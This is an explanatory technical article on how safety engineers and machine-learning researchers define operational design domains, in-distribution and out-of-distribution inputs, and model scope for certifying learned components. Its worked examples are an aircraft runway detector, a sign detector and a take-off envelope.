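# In-domain, in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs in the assurance of machine-learning components

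## The learned component, its operating limits and its training data

Engineers who put machine learning into aircraft or road vehicles must show that it will work safely in service, but they can test it on only a tiny fraction of the inputs it will receive. An input is in-domain when it arises under the operating conditions for which they designed the component. It is in-distribution when it is consistent with the data on which they trained and tested the component, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when it is not. Safety engineers developed the limits based on operating conditions, machine-learning researchers developed those based on data, and the two may differ.

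In a camera-based aircraft landing system, for example, a forward-facing camera takes pictures during the approach, a neural network draws a rectangle around the runway in each picture, and other software calculates the aircraft's position from where the runway lies in the image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a small network to detect the runway.

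### What the model does and what the component adds

A machine-learning model is a function that maps an input to an output using adjustable numbers called parameters. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, writes it as f: X → Y, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. For the runway detector, an input is an image and an output is a rectangle with a confidence score.

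Training sets the parameters. In supervised learning, the method used here, every training image has a label, the true rectangle. A learning algorithm runs the model on the images, uses a cost function to measure how far the outputs are from the labels, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference. The engineers then freeze the parameters. Running the frozen model on a new image is called inference.

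Pai points out that because the model is frozen, the same image will always produce the same rectangle, right or wrong, so the model's errors are systematic. A frozen model also does not wear out. The only randomness is in which images it receives.

Dario and colleagues count a detection as correct when the area shared by the predicted and true rectangles is at least 70% of the total area they cover together. An image counts as a failure if it contains a missed runway or a rectangle that matches no runway.

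A model goes into an aircraft as part of a larger unit that an engineer can install and test. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls this unit an "AI/ML constituent"; a plainer name is machine-learning component. Issue 02 of EASA's *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* defines it as a bounded collection of hardware and software that contains one or more models and the conventional pre-processing and post-processing they need. Pre-processing turns the camera signal into images of the size and format on which the engineers trained the model. Post-processing turns raw outputs into something the rest of the system can use, for example by dropping rectangles with a low confidence score.

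The parts a component adds to its model change the error rate, so a rate measured on the model alone may not apply to the component. Pai describes a component that warns pilots of No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis. Its network examines one image at a time, but the post-processing collects the results for twelve images and confirms a sign only when enough of them contain a detection. The component can report a sign correctly even if the model missed it in several images.

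### Why nobody can write the behaviour down in full

For conventional software, engineers write requirements and then code, and a reviewer can trace one to the other. This approach fails for a task such as finding the runway in a picture. Even for a grey-scale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels per pixel, there are 256 to the power of 10,000 possible images, a number with more than 24,000 digits. No requirement could list which of these images contain a runway, and no one has found a rule in terms of pixels that separates them from the rest.

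Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, describe the same difficulty in road vehicles. Engineers can specify a junction in terms of lanes, signs and traffic participants, but if the description must also include texture, illumination and pixels, the number of combinations becomes practically infinite. Engineers use neural networks for these tasks because training does not require a complete specification.

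The behaviour of a trained network comes from the data, the architecture and the training procedure together, and most of what the network extracts from an image has no meaning that a person could inspect. Abrecht and colleagues add that two networks can reach the same score in training and still fail on different inputs. Engineers cannot identify those inputs by reading the design, so they have to infer the network's behaviour from trials on data. That inference is reliable only to the extent that the trial data represent the inputs the network receives in service.

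### Operating conditions: the operational domain and the ODD

The usual way to limit what a component must handle is to declare an operational design domain (ODD). The idea came from road vehicles. The 2016 revision of SAE International's J3016 standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, defined an ODD as the specific conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is designed to function. ODD became the preferred term for much of what the 2014 version had called "driving mode". A manufacturer might restrict a system to a military base, to speeds under 25 mph or to daylight.

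EASA adapted the definition from the 2021 edition of J3016, applying it to the component rather than the vehicle. EASA defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given AI/ML constituent is specifically designed to ...". The definition also requires a set of operating parameters, each with a range and a distribution, and allows the range of one parameter to depend on the value of another. EASA has since put a Proposed Issue 03 of the paper out to consultation, so the wording may change.

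EASA uses a separate term, the operational domain (OD), for the whole system. The OD covers all foreseeable conditions in which the system has to work, including abnormal and emergency ones, and the ODD refines it to the level of detail that data collection requires. For example, a landing system might have to work at night and in rain, with the crew relying on radio guidance, while its camera component has an ODD of clear daylight only. Rain would then be inside the system's OD but outside the component's ODD. SAE International applies "ODD" to a driving system and EASA applies it to a component, so readers need to know which system or component an ODD describes.

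Dario and colleagues give their runway detector an ODD with four conditions:

- The runway has distinctive markings, such as a centreline.
- The aircraft is inside the approach cone of exactly one runway.
- The whole runway is visible in the image.
- It is clear daylight, with no fog, rain or other adverse weather.

The approach cone is a set of six ranges, three for the aircraft's position and three for its attitude.

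| Parameter | Meaning | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Along-track distance | Distance to the runway along the approach | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles |
| Vertical path angle | Steepness of the descent path | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Lateral path angle | Sideways offset from the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Roll | Bank to left or right | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch | Nose down or level | −8° to 0° |
| Yaw | Nose turned to left or right | −10° to 10° |

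An aircraft can check the cone condition with satellite positioning and inertial sensors, without using the image. The weather condition is harder to check because it requires a source of weather information. The four conditions do not cover the colour of the surrounding fields, tyre marks on the tarmac or the state of the lens, any of which can alter the image. Researchers also disagree about the level at which an ODD should be defined. Some use only variables of the vehicle and its surroundings, whereas *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) starts from the data.

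### Training data: the distribution and departures from it

A probability distribution over inputs describes how often each kind of input occurs. For the runway detector, it would describe how often images come from three miles out or from just before the threshold, how often the runway is concrete, and how often the sun is low. Two airlines can stay within every limit in the table and still produce very different distributions if one flies mostly to desert airports and the other mostly to coastal ones.

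Engineers have only samples from the distribution. The algorithm sets the parameters from a training set, and engineers hold back a test set to measure performance on images not used in training. The standard assumption is that the images in both sets are independent and identically distributed, meaning that they all come from the same distribution and that no image affects the choice of another.

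The assumption takes work to satisfy even roughly. Dario and colleagues started with 12,212 synthetic training images, made with Google Earth Studio for a public data set called LARD, and kept only the 7,868 (about 64%) that lay inside the approach cone. They split these images by runway, with 22 runways for training and 5 for checking progress during development, because two pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would have leaked training material into the check. The 2,212 synthetic test images came from 79 other runways.

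Abrecht and colleagues distinguish between distributions over the world as people describe it, such as weather and types of road user, and distributions over raw sensor data. Fitting a different camera to the aircraft changes the distribution of pixel values but not the landings themselves.

An image is in-distribution if it is consistent with the distribution behind the training and test data, though authors differ on whether in-distribution images may fall outside the ODD. EASA defines out-of-distribution data as data from a different distribution than the training set, and expects this to include data from another time, place or set of conditions. A single image does not show which distribution it came from, so in practice it is judged by how unusual it is compared with the training images.

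The literature commonly divides the departures into two types. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but leaves their correct labels unchanged. For example, defocusing the lens on a normal approach softens the edges in a picture of the runway, but the runway stays in the same place and the correct rectangle is the same. Dario and colleagues produced covariate shifts by altering their test images with fog, brightness, two kinds of blur and random noise, each at three strengths, while leaving the recorded position and attitude of the aircraft unchanged.

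Semantic shift changes what inputs contain. Suppose that no runway in the training set had the large painted cross that marks a runway as closed. A picture of such a runway may be sharp, bright and taken from the middle of the approach cone, and can meet all four conditions of the ODD, but its content is still new. The correct output is also unclear, because labelling the training set never required a decision on whether a closed runway counts. The model may well draw a rectangle around the runway with high confidence, even though aircraft may not land there.

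Both types of shift can develop gradually or be present from the start. Abrecht and colleagues give the change of seasons, ageing sensors and the appearance of electric scooters as examples of gradual shift. Older data sets do not contain electric scooters, and a detector would tend to classify them as pedestrians. Their examples of a mismatch from the start are a change of camera and the use of synthetic data. The runway detector has the latter problem because its training images are computer-generated. Dario and colleagues left the real footage in LARD out of their tests to avoid adapting the model to it, so their results concern synthetic landings.

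### From test results to service

In a 2026 paper for a meeting of the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA described AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. Reduced to its skeleton, the argument that such evidence has to support runs as follows:

1. The component reached a certain performance in validation, under these conditions and on this data.
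2. Future inputs will resemble those conditions and that data.
3. The component will therefore perform in service about as well as it did in validation.

Step 1 is documented, and an auditor can repeat the tests. Step 3 follows if step 2 is true. Most of the risk is in step 2, which is a claim about images that no one has taken yet.

Pai's definition of failure probability makes the dependence exact. Let e(x) be 1 if the model's output for input x is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let P(x) be the probability that x occurs. Then

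P(failure) = Σ e(x) · P(x), summed over all x in X.

Freezing the model fixes every e(x), but the failure rate can still change because P(x) depends on how and where the component is used. In an invented example, the runway detector fails on one in a hundred images taken within two nautical miles of the runway and on one in five taken from farther out. If distant images make up 5% of the test set, the measured failure rate is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.2, or about 2%. If an airline's crews switch the component on earlier in the approach, so that 40% of its images are distant, its failure rate is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 8.6%. The model is the same and every image lies inside the approach cone. The airline is therefore still within the ODD's parameter ranges, but it has arguably left the ODD under EASA's definition, which also includes the distribution of each parameter.

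"Resemble" in step 2 covers two comparisons, one with the declared conditions and one with the data, and an input can pass either and fail the other. The fog image fails both, since the ODD excludes fog and the training images show clear weather. The defocused image passes the first, because no declared condition concerns the lens, but fails the second. The model may still be wrong on an image that passes both. Its measured performance is an average over many images, so it does not guarantee a correct output for any particular one.

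Engineers can influence step 2 by adding a runtime monitor, a part that checks inputs, internal states or outputs during operation and can reject them. An input filter is a monitor or pre-processing step that stops or diverts an input before the model uses it. Fallback is what the system does after a rejection. For example, the runway component might withhold its rectangle while the crew continue on other guidance or abandon the approach.

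Road-vehicle practice has the same structure. SAE International defines fallback for a driving system as taking over the driving task, or bringing the vehicle to a condition of minimal risk, after a relevant failure or on leaving the ODD. The University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment* calls for evidence from developers that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. With such parts in place, step 2 needs to hold only for the inputs that the filter lets through. A filter strict enough to stop most unsuitable images will also reject some that the model would have handled correctly, which reduces availability.

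## How in-domain, in-distribution and correctly handled inputs differ

Engineers could design an input filter to admit images that meet the declared operating conditions, images that resemble the training data, or images that the model will handle correctly. These sets overlap, but an image can belong to any one of them without belonging to the others. Authors disagree about where the boundaries lie and what to call the sets.

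### Definitions based on the input space and the task

According to Pai, pre-processing or the wider system architecture should ensure that a component receives only inputs that are both in-domain and in-distribution. Pai calls an input in-domain (or "in-ODD") when it is consistent with the component's defined input space, and in-distribution when it is consistent with the functional intent, the task the engineers had in mind when they trained the model.

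The two terms seem to correspond to two probability distributions, which Pai introduces in the same order as the terms but does not explicitly pair with them. Let X be the image and Y the correct output, which is "sign" or "no sign" for the detector of No Entry signs. The marginal distribution P(X) gives the frequency of each image regardless of the correct output, and Pai takes it to reflect the operating environment. The conditional distribution P(X | Y) gives the frequency of each image among those with the same correct output, and Pai takes it to reflect the functional intent. The marginal is printed as Pr_{X|Y}(X), but the conditional subscript is apparently a mistake, because the text calls the distribution marginal and uses the plain subscript X elsewhere.

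The sign detector illustrates the definitions, although Pai does not apply them to it. Suppose engineers designed the detector for taxiing in daylight. A night image is not in-domain, whether or not it contains a sign. Now suppose the sun has faded one airport's signs from red to pale pink. A daylight image of a faded sign is in-domain, but it is not in-distribution because it is very unusual among images whose correct output is "sign".

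The two distributions are linked by

P(X) = P(X | sign) · P(sign) + P(X | no sign) · P(no sign).

If one image in a hundred contains a sign, fading every sign at the airport would alter at most 1% of the marginal distribution of images. Engineers who compared only that distribution with the training data would find almost no difference, even though the detector might be missing every sign.

The "no sign" images can change in the same way. When deriving requirements for the detector, Pai assumes that the scene contains nothing that could be mistaken for a No Entry sign. A red and white advertising board beside the taxiway would violate that assumption, even though a daylight picture of it is in-domain.

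### Definitions based on the training data

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the in-distribution domain as all inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training set, which by convention includes the test set. Dario and colleagues adopt this definition and describe it as the general one in research on machine-learning safety. The two groups share three authors, so their agreement is not independent.

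This definition does not depend on what the engineers intended. If they meant the detector to recognise snow-covered signs but never collected pictures of any, such a picture fits the functional intent and is arguably in-distribution for Pai, but it is out-of-distribution for Guérin and colleagues. Conversely, if the engineers accidentally included car-park pictures in the training set, more pictures of that kind would be in-distribution under the training-data definition, although they have nothing to do with the task.

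### The four combinations of ODD and distribution

Dario and colleagues point out that, under the training-data definition, the ODD and the in-distribution domain are in theory unrelated. An input can be in both, only in the ODD, only in the in-distribution domain, or in neither, and the runway detector provides an example of each.

| | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | A sharp daylight image from two nautical miles out, much like many training images | The same image with the lens out of focus |
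| **Outside the ODD** | An image from outside the approach cone, for a network trained on the whole LARD data set | An image of a runway in fog |

Inputs can fall in the lower left cell when the training data include images from outside the ODD. In LARD, many of the training images lie outside the approach cone, and a network trained on the whole set might handle such images well. The aircraft should still not rely on the network's output there, because nobody has argued that the component is safe under those conditions.

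The defocused image poses the opposite problem, because a monitor that checks only the aircraft's position and attitude will accept it.

Whether the fog image is inside the ODD depends on which conditions the system can check. The declared ODD excludes fog, so the image is outside it. But LARD records no weather data, so in their experiment Dario and colleagues treat the ODD as if it consisted of the approach cone alone. The image is inside this monitored ODD and is only out-of-distribution.

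Pai would question whether the upper right cell should contain much. In Pai's view, when a model mishandles an abnormal input, the engineers have defined the ODD and its input distribution inadequately, and both should cover aberrant and limiting inputs as well as normal ones. Aviation engineers similarly treat a lack of robustness in conventional software as a fault in the requirements. Under this approach, engineers would have to specify how much defocus the detector must tolerate. The cell would still not be empty, because engineers can specify only the abnormalities they think of.

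The two boundaries also move closer together when engineers define the ODD by properties of the image. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a railway example in which experts limited the image's brightness, its rotation (between −30° and +30°) and the displacement of the photographed part (up to 5 millimetres). Software can check these limits on the image itself, and the study compares this task to detecting data drift, a significant change in the data compared with the training set. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) constructs the ODD from data, with an explicit constraint to keep it consistent with out-of-distribution data. The boundaries can still differ, because a railway part with an unfamiliar coating could meet all three limits on the image and look unlike anything in the training set.

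### Model scope

Neither boundary shows whether the model will be right. For that purpose Guérin and colleagues define the model scope, the set of inputs on which a particular model f is correct:

D_f = { x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x) }

Here Ω is an idealised function that always returns the true answer. The in-distribution domain depends only on the task and the training data, whereas the scope is specific to each model, so two networks trained on the same images will probably have different scopes.

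Guérin and colleagues show both kinds of mismatch using the ResNet-34 network and CIFAR-10, a public set of small photographs in ten classes. The network misclassified an unaltered test picture of a frog. This is an in-distribution error because the picture resembles the training data. They also brightened pictures so strongly that the network misclassified most of them, but it still classified one of a cat correctly. This is a correct answer on an input that most people would call out-of-distribution.

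A monitor that rejected exactly the out-of-distribution inputs would therefore wrongly accept the frog, which is a safety problem, and wrongly reject the cat, which reduces availability. The clearest example of the safety problem is a training image that the model misclassifies. The image is certainly in-distribution but lies outside the scope, and Guérin and colleagues argue that it is counterproductive to expect a monitor to accept it.

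A classifier cannot correctly label an out-of-distribution input that belongs to a new class. If a network can answer only "cat" or "dog", for example, both answers are wrong for a picture of a frog. All inputs from new classes therefore lie outside the scope, and rejecting them loses no correct answers.

Researchers disagree about how to classify adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input, usually imperceptibly, to make the model fail. Guérin and colleagues report that researchers on out-of-distribution detection commonly count attacked images as out-of-distribution, alongside new classes and covariate shift. Dario and colleagues treat the attacks as a source of in-distribution errors. An engineer who follows the first convention will expect an input check to catch an attack, while one who follows the second will look for signs of failure inside the model.

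Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a runtime monitor by how well it detects the model's errors. They regard out-of-distribution detection as a proxy for this task, based on the belief that a network has learned only what its training data contain. Developers do not need the proxy when they evaluate a monitor, because they can use labelled images to calculate which predictions are wrong. In service there are no labels. Dario and colleagues call the definition of model scope purely theoretical, because applying it would require the true answer and the model's prediction for every possible input. Scope can therefore serve as the standard for testing a monitor, but a monitor in service must use another signal to decide which inputs to reject.

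Many detectors labelled "out-of-distribution" use the model's features, which are the numbers it calculates internally from an image, or its logits, which are the raw scores it assigns to each class. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that such detectors test whether the features are atypical or the prediction is unconfident, not whether the input came from another distribution. If the learned features do not separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, no threshold on those features will.

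Dario and colleagues accept much the same diagnosis but keep the detectors and rename them. They reserve "OOD monitor" for methods that examine the input data, possibly with additional information about that data, and use "out-of-model-scope monitor" for any method that uses the model's internal values or outputs. They reason that nobody can tell from an abnormal internal value whether the image was unusual or the model misread an ordinary one.

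### Why Dario and colleagues draw the training distribution inside the ODD

An input can be inside or outside the ODD, in or out of the distribution, and in or out of the model scope, which makes eight combinations. Dario and colleagues reduce them to five in a diagram of the input space. They draw the in-distribution domain and the model scope as overlapping regions, both wholly inside the ODD. Everything outside the ODD forms a single region, regardless of whether an input there is familiar or whether the model would handle it correctly.

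They reason that training data should lie inside the ODD because engineers generally specify the ODD first and then collect or generate data to represent it, as safety authorities recommend. They disregard inputs outside the ODD that a model may well handle correctly, because the model should never receive them.

Both choices are stipulations, and Dario and colleagues present them as such. The first did not hold for LARD until they deleted the images outside the approach cone. Other engineers may have good reason to keep such images. Abrecht and colleagues note that data from different sensor types or mounting positions can be useful in training if used carefully. A training set that includes such data could extend beyond the ODD, and the diagram would then no longer describe it.

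Under this stipulation, every input that threatens the model has exactly one name. An input outside the ODD is an ODD violation. An input inside the ODD but outside the training distribution is an OOD threat. An in-distribution input that the model gets wrong is an ID error. Dario and colleagues assign a type of monitor to each. ODD violations and OOD threats are only potential failures, since the model may still answer such inputs correctly. "OOD threat" is narrower than the usual meaning of out-of-distribution, because it excludes everything outside the ODD.

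### Whether one input can be out-of-distribution

Guérin and colleagues doubt that the in-distribution domain has an edge, although we have so far treated it as a set with one, like the approach cone. They brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps and measured ResNet-34's accuracy at each step.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (original images) | 0.937 |
| 2 | 0.804 |
| 3 | 0.552 |
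| 4 | 0.379 |

Accuracy falls steadily, and there is no obvious point at which the images become out-of-distribution. At factor 2 the network makes about three times as many errors as on the originals but still classifies four in five images correctly. At factor 4 even the correct label is uncertain for some images, and Guérin and colleagues ask whether one bleached picture still shows a dog.

Human judgement does not settle whether an input is out-of-distribution. For their 2022 benchmark, Wang and colleagues had two people label images independently and counted an image as out-of-distribution only if both agreed. Guérin and colleagues object that the images that are difficult for people are not necessarily the ones that are difficult for a network.

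Part of the difficulty is that a single picture does not show which distribution it came from. *Joint Distribution across Representation Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) states the problem formally with a training distribution P and another distribution Q far away from it, and for a single input x it seeks the probability that x is in-distribution. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under P and Q, and r is the share of inputs in service that come from Q, Bayes' rule gives

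P(in-distribution | x) = (1 − r) · p(x) / [(1 − r) · p(x) + r · q(x)].

Suppose an image is ten times as probable under Q as under P. If 1% of inputs come from Q, the probability that the image is in-distribution is about 91%. If 20% do, it falls to about 29%, although the image and the training data are the same. The probability depends on q and r, and developers know neither before the component enters service. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) raised a related difficulty in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*. They noted that the field had no standard problem definition and that the outliers used in development may differ from those met in the application, so tests with only two data sets can give optimistic results.

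One way to try to avoid these unknowns is to use a geometric boundary, such as the convex hull of the training set. The hull consists of all weighted averages of the training images, with non-negative weights that add up to one. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. Researchers often call a prediction inside the hull interpolation and one outside it extrapolation. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue from theory and experiments that a new sample almost surely falls outside the hull in data sets with more than 100 dimensions.

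A simplified calculation shows why. A point lies outside the hull if any of its coordinates falls outside the range of the training points. With 1,000 training points, a new point from the same distribution has a 999/1001 probability of falling within that range on a given coordinate. With 3,000 independent coordinates, roughly the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the probability of falling within the range on all of them is (999/1001)^3000, or about 0.25%. Real pixels are not independent, but the hull is also much smaller than the box formed by these ranges.

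A test image drawn from the same distribution as the training images is in-distribution even if it lies outside their convex hull. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when training and test samples are independent draws from the same distribution, because most of the volume lies near the boundary. Guérin and colleagues therefore go too far when they infer that only the training images are unambiguously in-distribution. The finding of Balestriero and colleagues shows that the hull is a poor boundary for the in-distribution domain, and they also question its value as an indicator of how well a model will generalise.

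Distance from the training set may be more informative than membership of its convex hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that all CIFAR-10 test images lie outside the training hull but not very far outside, extrapolating by about 27% of the hull's diameter. In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) examined the last hidden layer of typical networks, where each image is represented as a set of features, and found most test samples inside the hull. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) had claimed the opposite for feature spaces. This disagreement matters less for monitoring because Bonnasse-Gahot also found that several measures of closeness to the training set tracked accuracy better than hull membership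 did. Someone still has to choose a threshold, since closeness is a matter of degree.

Guérin and colleagues suggest a less ambiguous definition, which applies to sets of inputs. A set of images is out-of-distribution if the model's accuracy on it falls below a threshold the user chooses. With a threshold of 0.75, the images brightened by a factor of 2 are in-distribution and those brightened by 3 are not. With a threshold of 0.5, only those brightened by 4 are out-of-distribution.

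Someone still has to choose the threshold, but the answer is then definite. The definition could help an operator notice a decline in performance over a run of consecutive inputs, provided someone can obtain the correct answers. It cannot help a filter that has to accept or reject each image individually, because the network still classifies 38% of the images in the worst set correctly. Under this definition, "out-of-distribution" also depends on the model, much as model scope does.

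### Gaps in the data and gaps in the learning

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides inputs by the cause of the problem. The outermost region, W, contains all the data that a system could experience. W contains C, the autonomous system's ODD, and C contains M, the part of the ODD that the model represents. M has holes, labelled B. For a vehicle at the highest level of automation, which has to drive anywhere, C is the same as W.

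They illustrate the regions with a traffic-sign detector for cars sold in Europe:

- A Chinese traffic sign lies outside C, because nobody designed the car for Chinese roads.
- A rare European sign lies in C but outside M. It appears in too few training images for the model to learn it.
- Another European sign lies in B. The developers chose training settings that gave the best overall score, and the resulting model did not learn this sign.

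Each cause calls for a different remedy. More pictures of the rare sign may extend M, but they may not correct a failure that comes from the training settings. For the Chinese sign, the manufacturer can either extend the ODD and start collecting data or keep the car off Chinese roads.

M does not exactly match either the in-distribution domain or the model scope of Guérin and colleagues. The rare sign appeared only a few times in the training set. The sign in B may have been well represented there, in which case Dario and colleagues would call a failure to recognise it an in-distribution error. Hodge and colleagues call both signs out-of-distribution with respect to M.

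### Distributions over conditions and over sensor data

Even authors who agree to compare an input with "the distribution" may mean either of the two that Abrecht and colleagues distinguish, one over described conditions and one over sensor data. The second depends on the first. If w stands for the described conditions and k for the sensor, then

P_k(x) = Σ P_k(x | w) · P(w), summed over all w.

A camera and a laser scanner on the same car share P(w), because they travel the same roads in the same weather, but each has its own P_k(x | w). If the car begins to drive more often at dusk, P(w) changes and the camera's data change too. Replacing the camera changes only P_k(x | w).

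The extra dusk driving and the new camera are both covariate shifts, which in the notation of Hodge and colleagues change p(x) but not p(y | x). The term therefore does not distinguish between them. An operator can detect the extra dusk driving from a log of journey times, but someone has to compare the images to detect the effect of the new camera.

### Two meanings of "OOD detection"

Hodge and colleagues write that a system's safety claims hold only within its ODD, and that out-of-distribution (OOD) detection should be used to detect when the system has left the ODD. Dario and colleagues use an ODD monitor for that and apply OOD monitoring only to inputs inside the ODD.

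Sicking, Akila and colleagues (2022) use a third vocabulary in *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems*. They call inputs from within the ODD "in-data" and expand OOD as "out-of-data". They also warn that the abbreviations ODD and OOD are easy to confuse although their meanings are nearly opposite. They give the uncertainty estimator, which estimates how reliable a model's output is, its own ODD. This ODD is often wider than the model's, because the estimator should still work where the model no longer does. An image that is out-of-domain for the model can therefore be in-domain for the estimator.

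Applied to two images from the runway detector, the definitions produce the following labels.

| | Runway in fog | Familiar daylight image that the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pai | Not in-domain | In-domain and in-distribution |
| Guérin and colleagues | Out-of-distribution, by covariate shift | In-distribution, outside the model scope |
| Dario and colleagues | ODD violation | In-distribution error |
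| Hodge and colleagues | Out-of-distribution with respect to the ODD | Out-of-distribution with respect to the model |
| Sicking and colleagues | Out-of-data | In-data |

The clash can cause a safety problem when one team writes the requirement and another supplies the detector. Suppose a safety engineer asks for "OOD detection" so that the runway component will detect when the aircraft leaves the approach cone. The supplier delivers a detector that compares each image with the training data, which are the whole of LARD. More than a third of those images come from outside the cone, so the detector will tend to accept such images, although the engineer wanted it to reject them.

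## Sorting operational data by declared limits, with a flight envelope as the example

An engineer who writes a filter has to decide whether it will enforce the limits of the aircraft system, the component or the model. Kaakai and colleagues sort the inputs a system may receive by comparing them with the declared limits at each of these layers. Their work came out of a joint effort by committee G-34 of SAE International and working group WG-114 of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, to write a certification standard for machine learning in aviation. Pai, who co-wrote the paper, later gave a definition of in-distribution that also refers to the functional intent.

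### An ODD for each layer

Aviation engineers divide the operational domain the way they divide requirements. They give each subsystem the part of the domain where it has to work, then do the same for each component in the subsystem and each model in the component. Kaakai and colleagues call each of these parts an ODD, so a component with two models involves three ODDs, one for the component and one for each model.

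A component's range for a parameter is often narrower than the system's. As an exception, EASA allows a component's range for one or a few parameters to extend beyond the system's, to improve the model's performance there.

In *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) narrowed the runway detector's domain in stages. They began with the approach cone, derived from aeronautical standards. They then required that the aircraft be in the approach cone of only one runway, because they reasoned that an object detector could hardly choose between parallel runways. Last, they required clear daylight, because Google Earth Studio, the source of the training data, could not simulate bad weather or produce realistic night images. This requirement became obsolete when they added a second image generator. They note that engineers must take such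 restrictions back to the system level for negotiation.

Kaakai and colleagues describe an ODD with parameters, which they put into three groups:

- **Environmental parameters** concern conditions outside the aircraft system, such as air temperature, wind, rain and dust. For optical sensors they also include brightness, contrast and blur.
- **Operational parameters** concern the system itself, such as altitude, speed, pitch and roll.
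- **System health parameters** state whether the system has to work only when everything is intact, or also with worn parts, failed sensors or a damaged control surface.

As in EASA's definition, each parameter has a range and, where relevant, a distribution. The runway detector's four conditions include no system health parameter.

### The take-off envelope

A flight envelope gives the combinations of altitude and speed at which an aircraft may fly. Kaakai and colleagues express speed as a Mach number, the ratio of true airspeed to the local speed of sound. They draw a notional envelope for all phases of flight and assign the take-off part to a subsystem that contains one component with one model.

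| Layer | Mach number | Altitude | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component, as specified | 0 to 0.4 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft | |
| Model | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 15,000 ft | Too few recorded take-offs from below sea level |
| Component, as operated | 0 to 0.5 | −1,300 to 15,000 ft | Heavy cargo aircraft can exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off |

The last row describes what might happen in service. If the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, the limit of Mach 0.4 is correct. Otherwise, a requirement is missing, and operators will discover this when cargo aircraft begin to use the component.

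The regions are not full rectangles, because they all exclude the corner at Mach 0 and 15,000 ft. An aircraft at Mach 0 is standing on a runway, and there are no runways at that altitude.

### Categories and kinds of data

Kaakai and colleagues define the following categories. The examples use the model's ODD.

| Category | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | In the interior of the ODD | Mach 0.3 at 5,000 ft |
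| Edge case | On the boundary, with exactly one parameter at a valid extreme | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft |
| Feasible corner case | At a vertex of the ODD and part of the functional intent | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft |
| Infeasible corner case | At extreme values that do not occur together in the intended use | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.45 at 2,000 ft |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of an error in handling the data | 20,000 ft wrongly scaled to 2,000 ft |
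| Novelty | Inside the declared limits, but it would be outside if the engineers had declared another relevant parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air |

Infeasible corner cases are a special case of outliers. Outliers, inliers and novelties together make up the anomalies.

An input's category depends on whether it is compared with the model's ODD or the component's. Mach 0.1 at 0 ft is an edge case for the model, whose ODD ends at sea level, but nominal for the component, whose ODD extends down to −1,300 ft. Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the component.

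Besides its category, each input has a kind, which depends on whether the developers used it and on which layers should process it. In-sample data took part in the model's development, and out-of-sample data did not. Both lie inside the model's ODD, and together they fill it:

inside the model's ODD = in-sample ∪ out-of-sample

inside the component's ODD = inside the model's ODD ∪ outside the model's ODD

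The second line makes sense only if "outside the model's ODD" covers only data that is still within the component's ODD. Data outside the component's ODD is the last kind. The second line also implies that a model's ODD can never extend beyond its component's.

Kaakai and colleagues label the test points in their example in-sample, which leaves "out-of-sample" for data that the model first receives in operation. This differs from common statistical usage, in which a held-out test set is out-of-sample. An out-of-sample input can still be in-distribution. For example, a new take-off at Mach 0.3 and 5,000 ft is out-of-sample even if it closely resembles thousands of recorded ones.

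### Five inputs and the layers that have to handle them

Kaakai and colleagues combine category and kind to decide what each layer must do. Their analysis gives these results for five take-off inputs.

| Input | For the model | For the component | Where the remedy lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.3, 5,000 ft | Nominal | Nominal | The model processes the input |
| Mach 0.3, −500 ft | Outlier | Nominal | The component keeps it from the model and deals with it by other means |
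| Mach 0.45, 2,000 ft | Outlier | Outlier | The subsystem keeps it from the component |
| Mach 0.35, 20,000 ft scaled to 2,000 ft | Inlier | Inlier | A layer with a second source of altitude compares the two |
| Mach 0.3, 14,000 ft, warm air | Novelty | Novelty | Engineers find the missing parameter during design; an output monitor may catch some errors |

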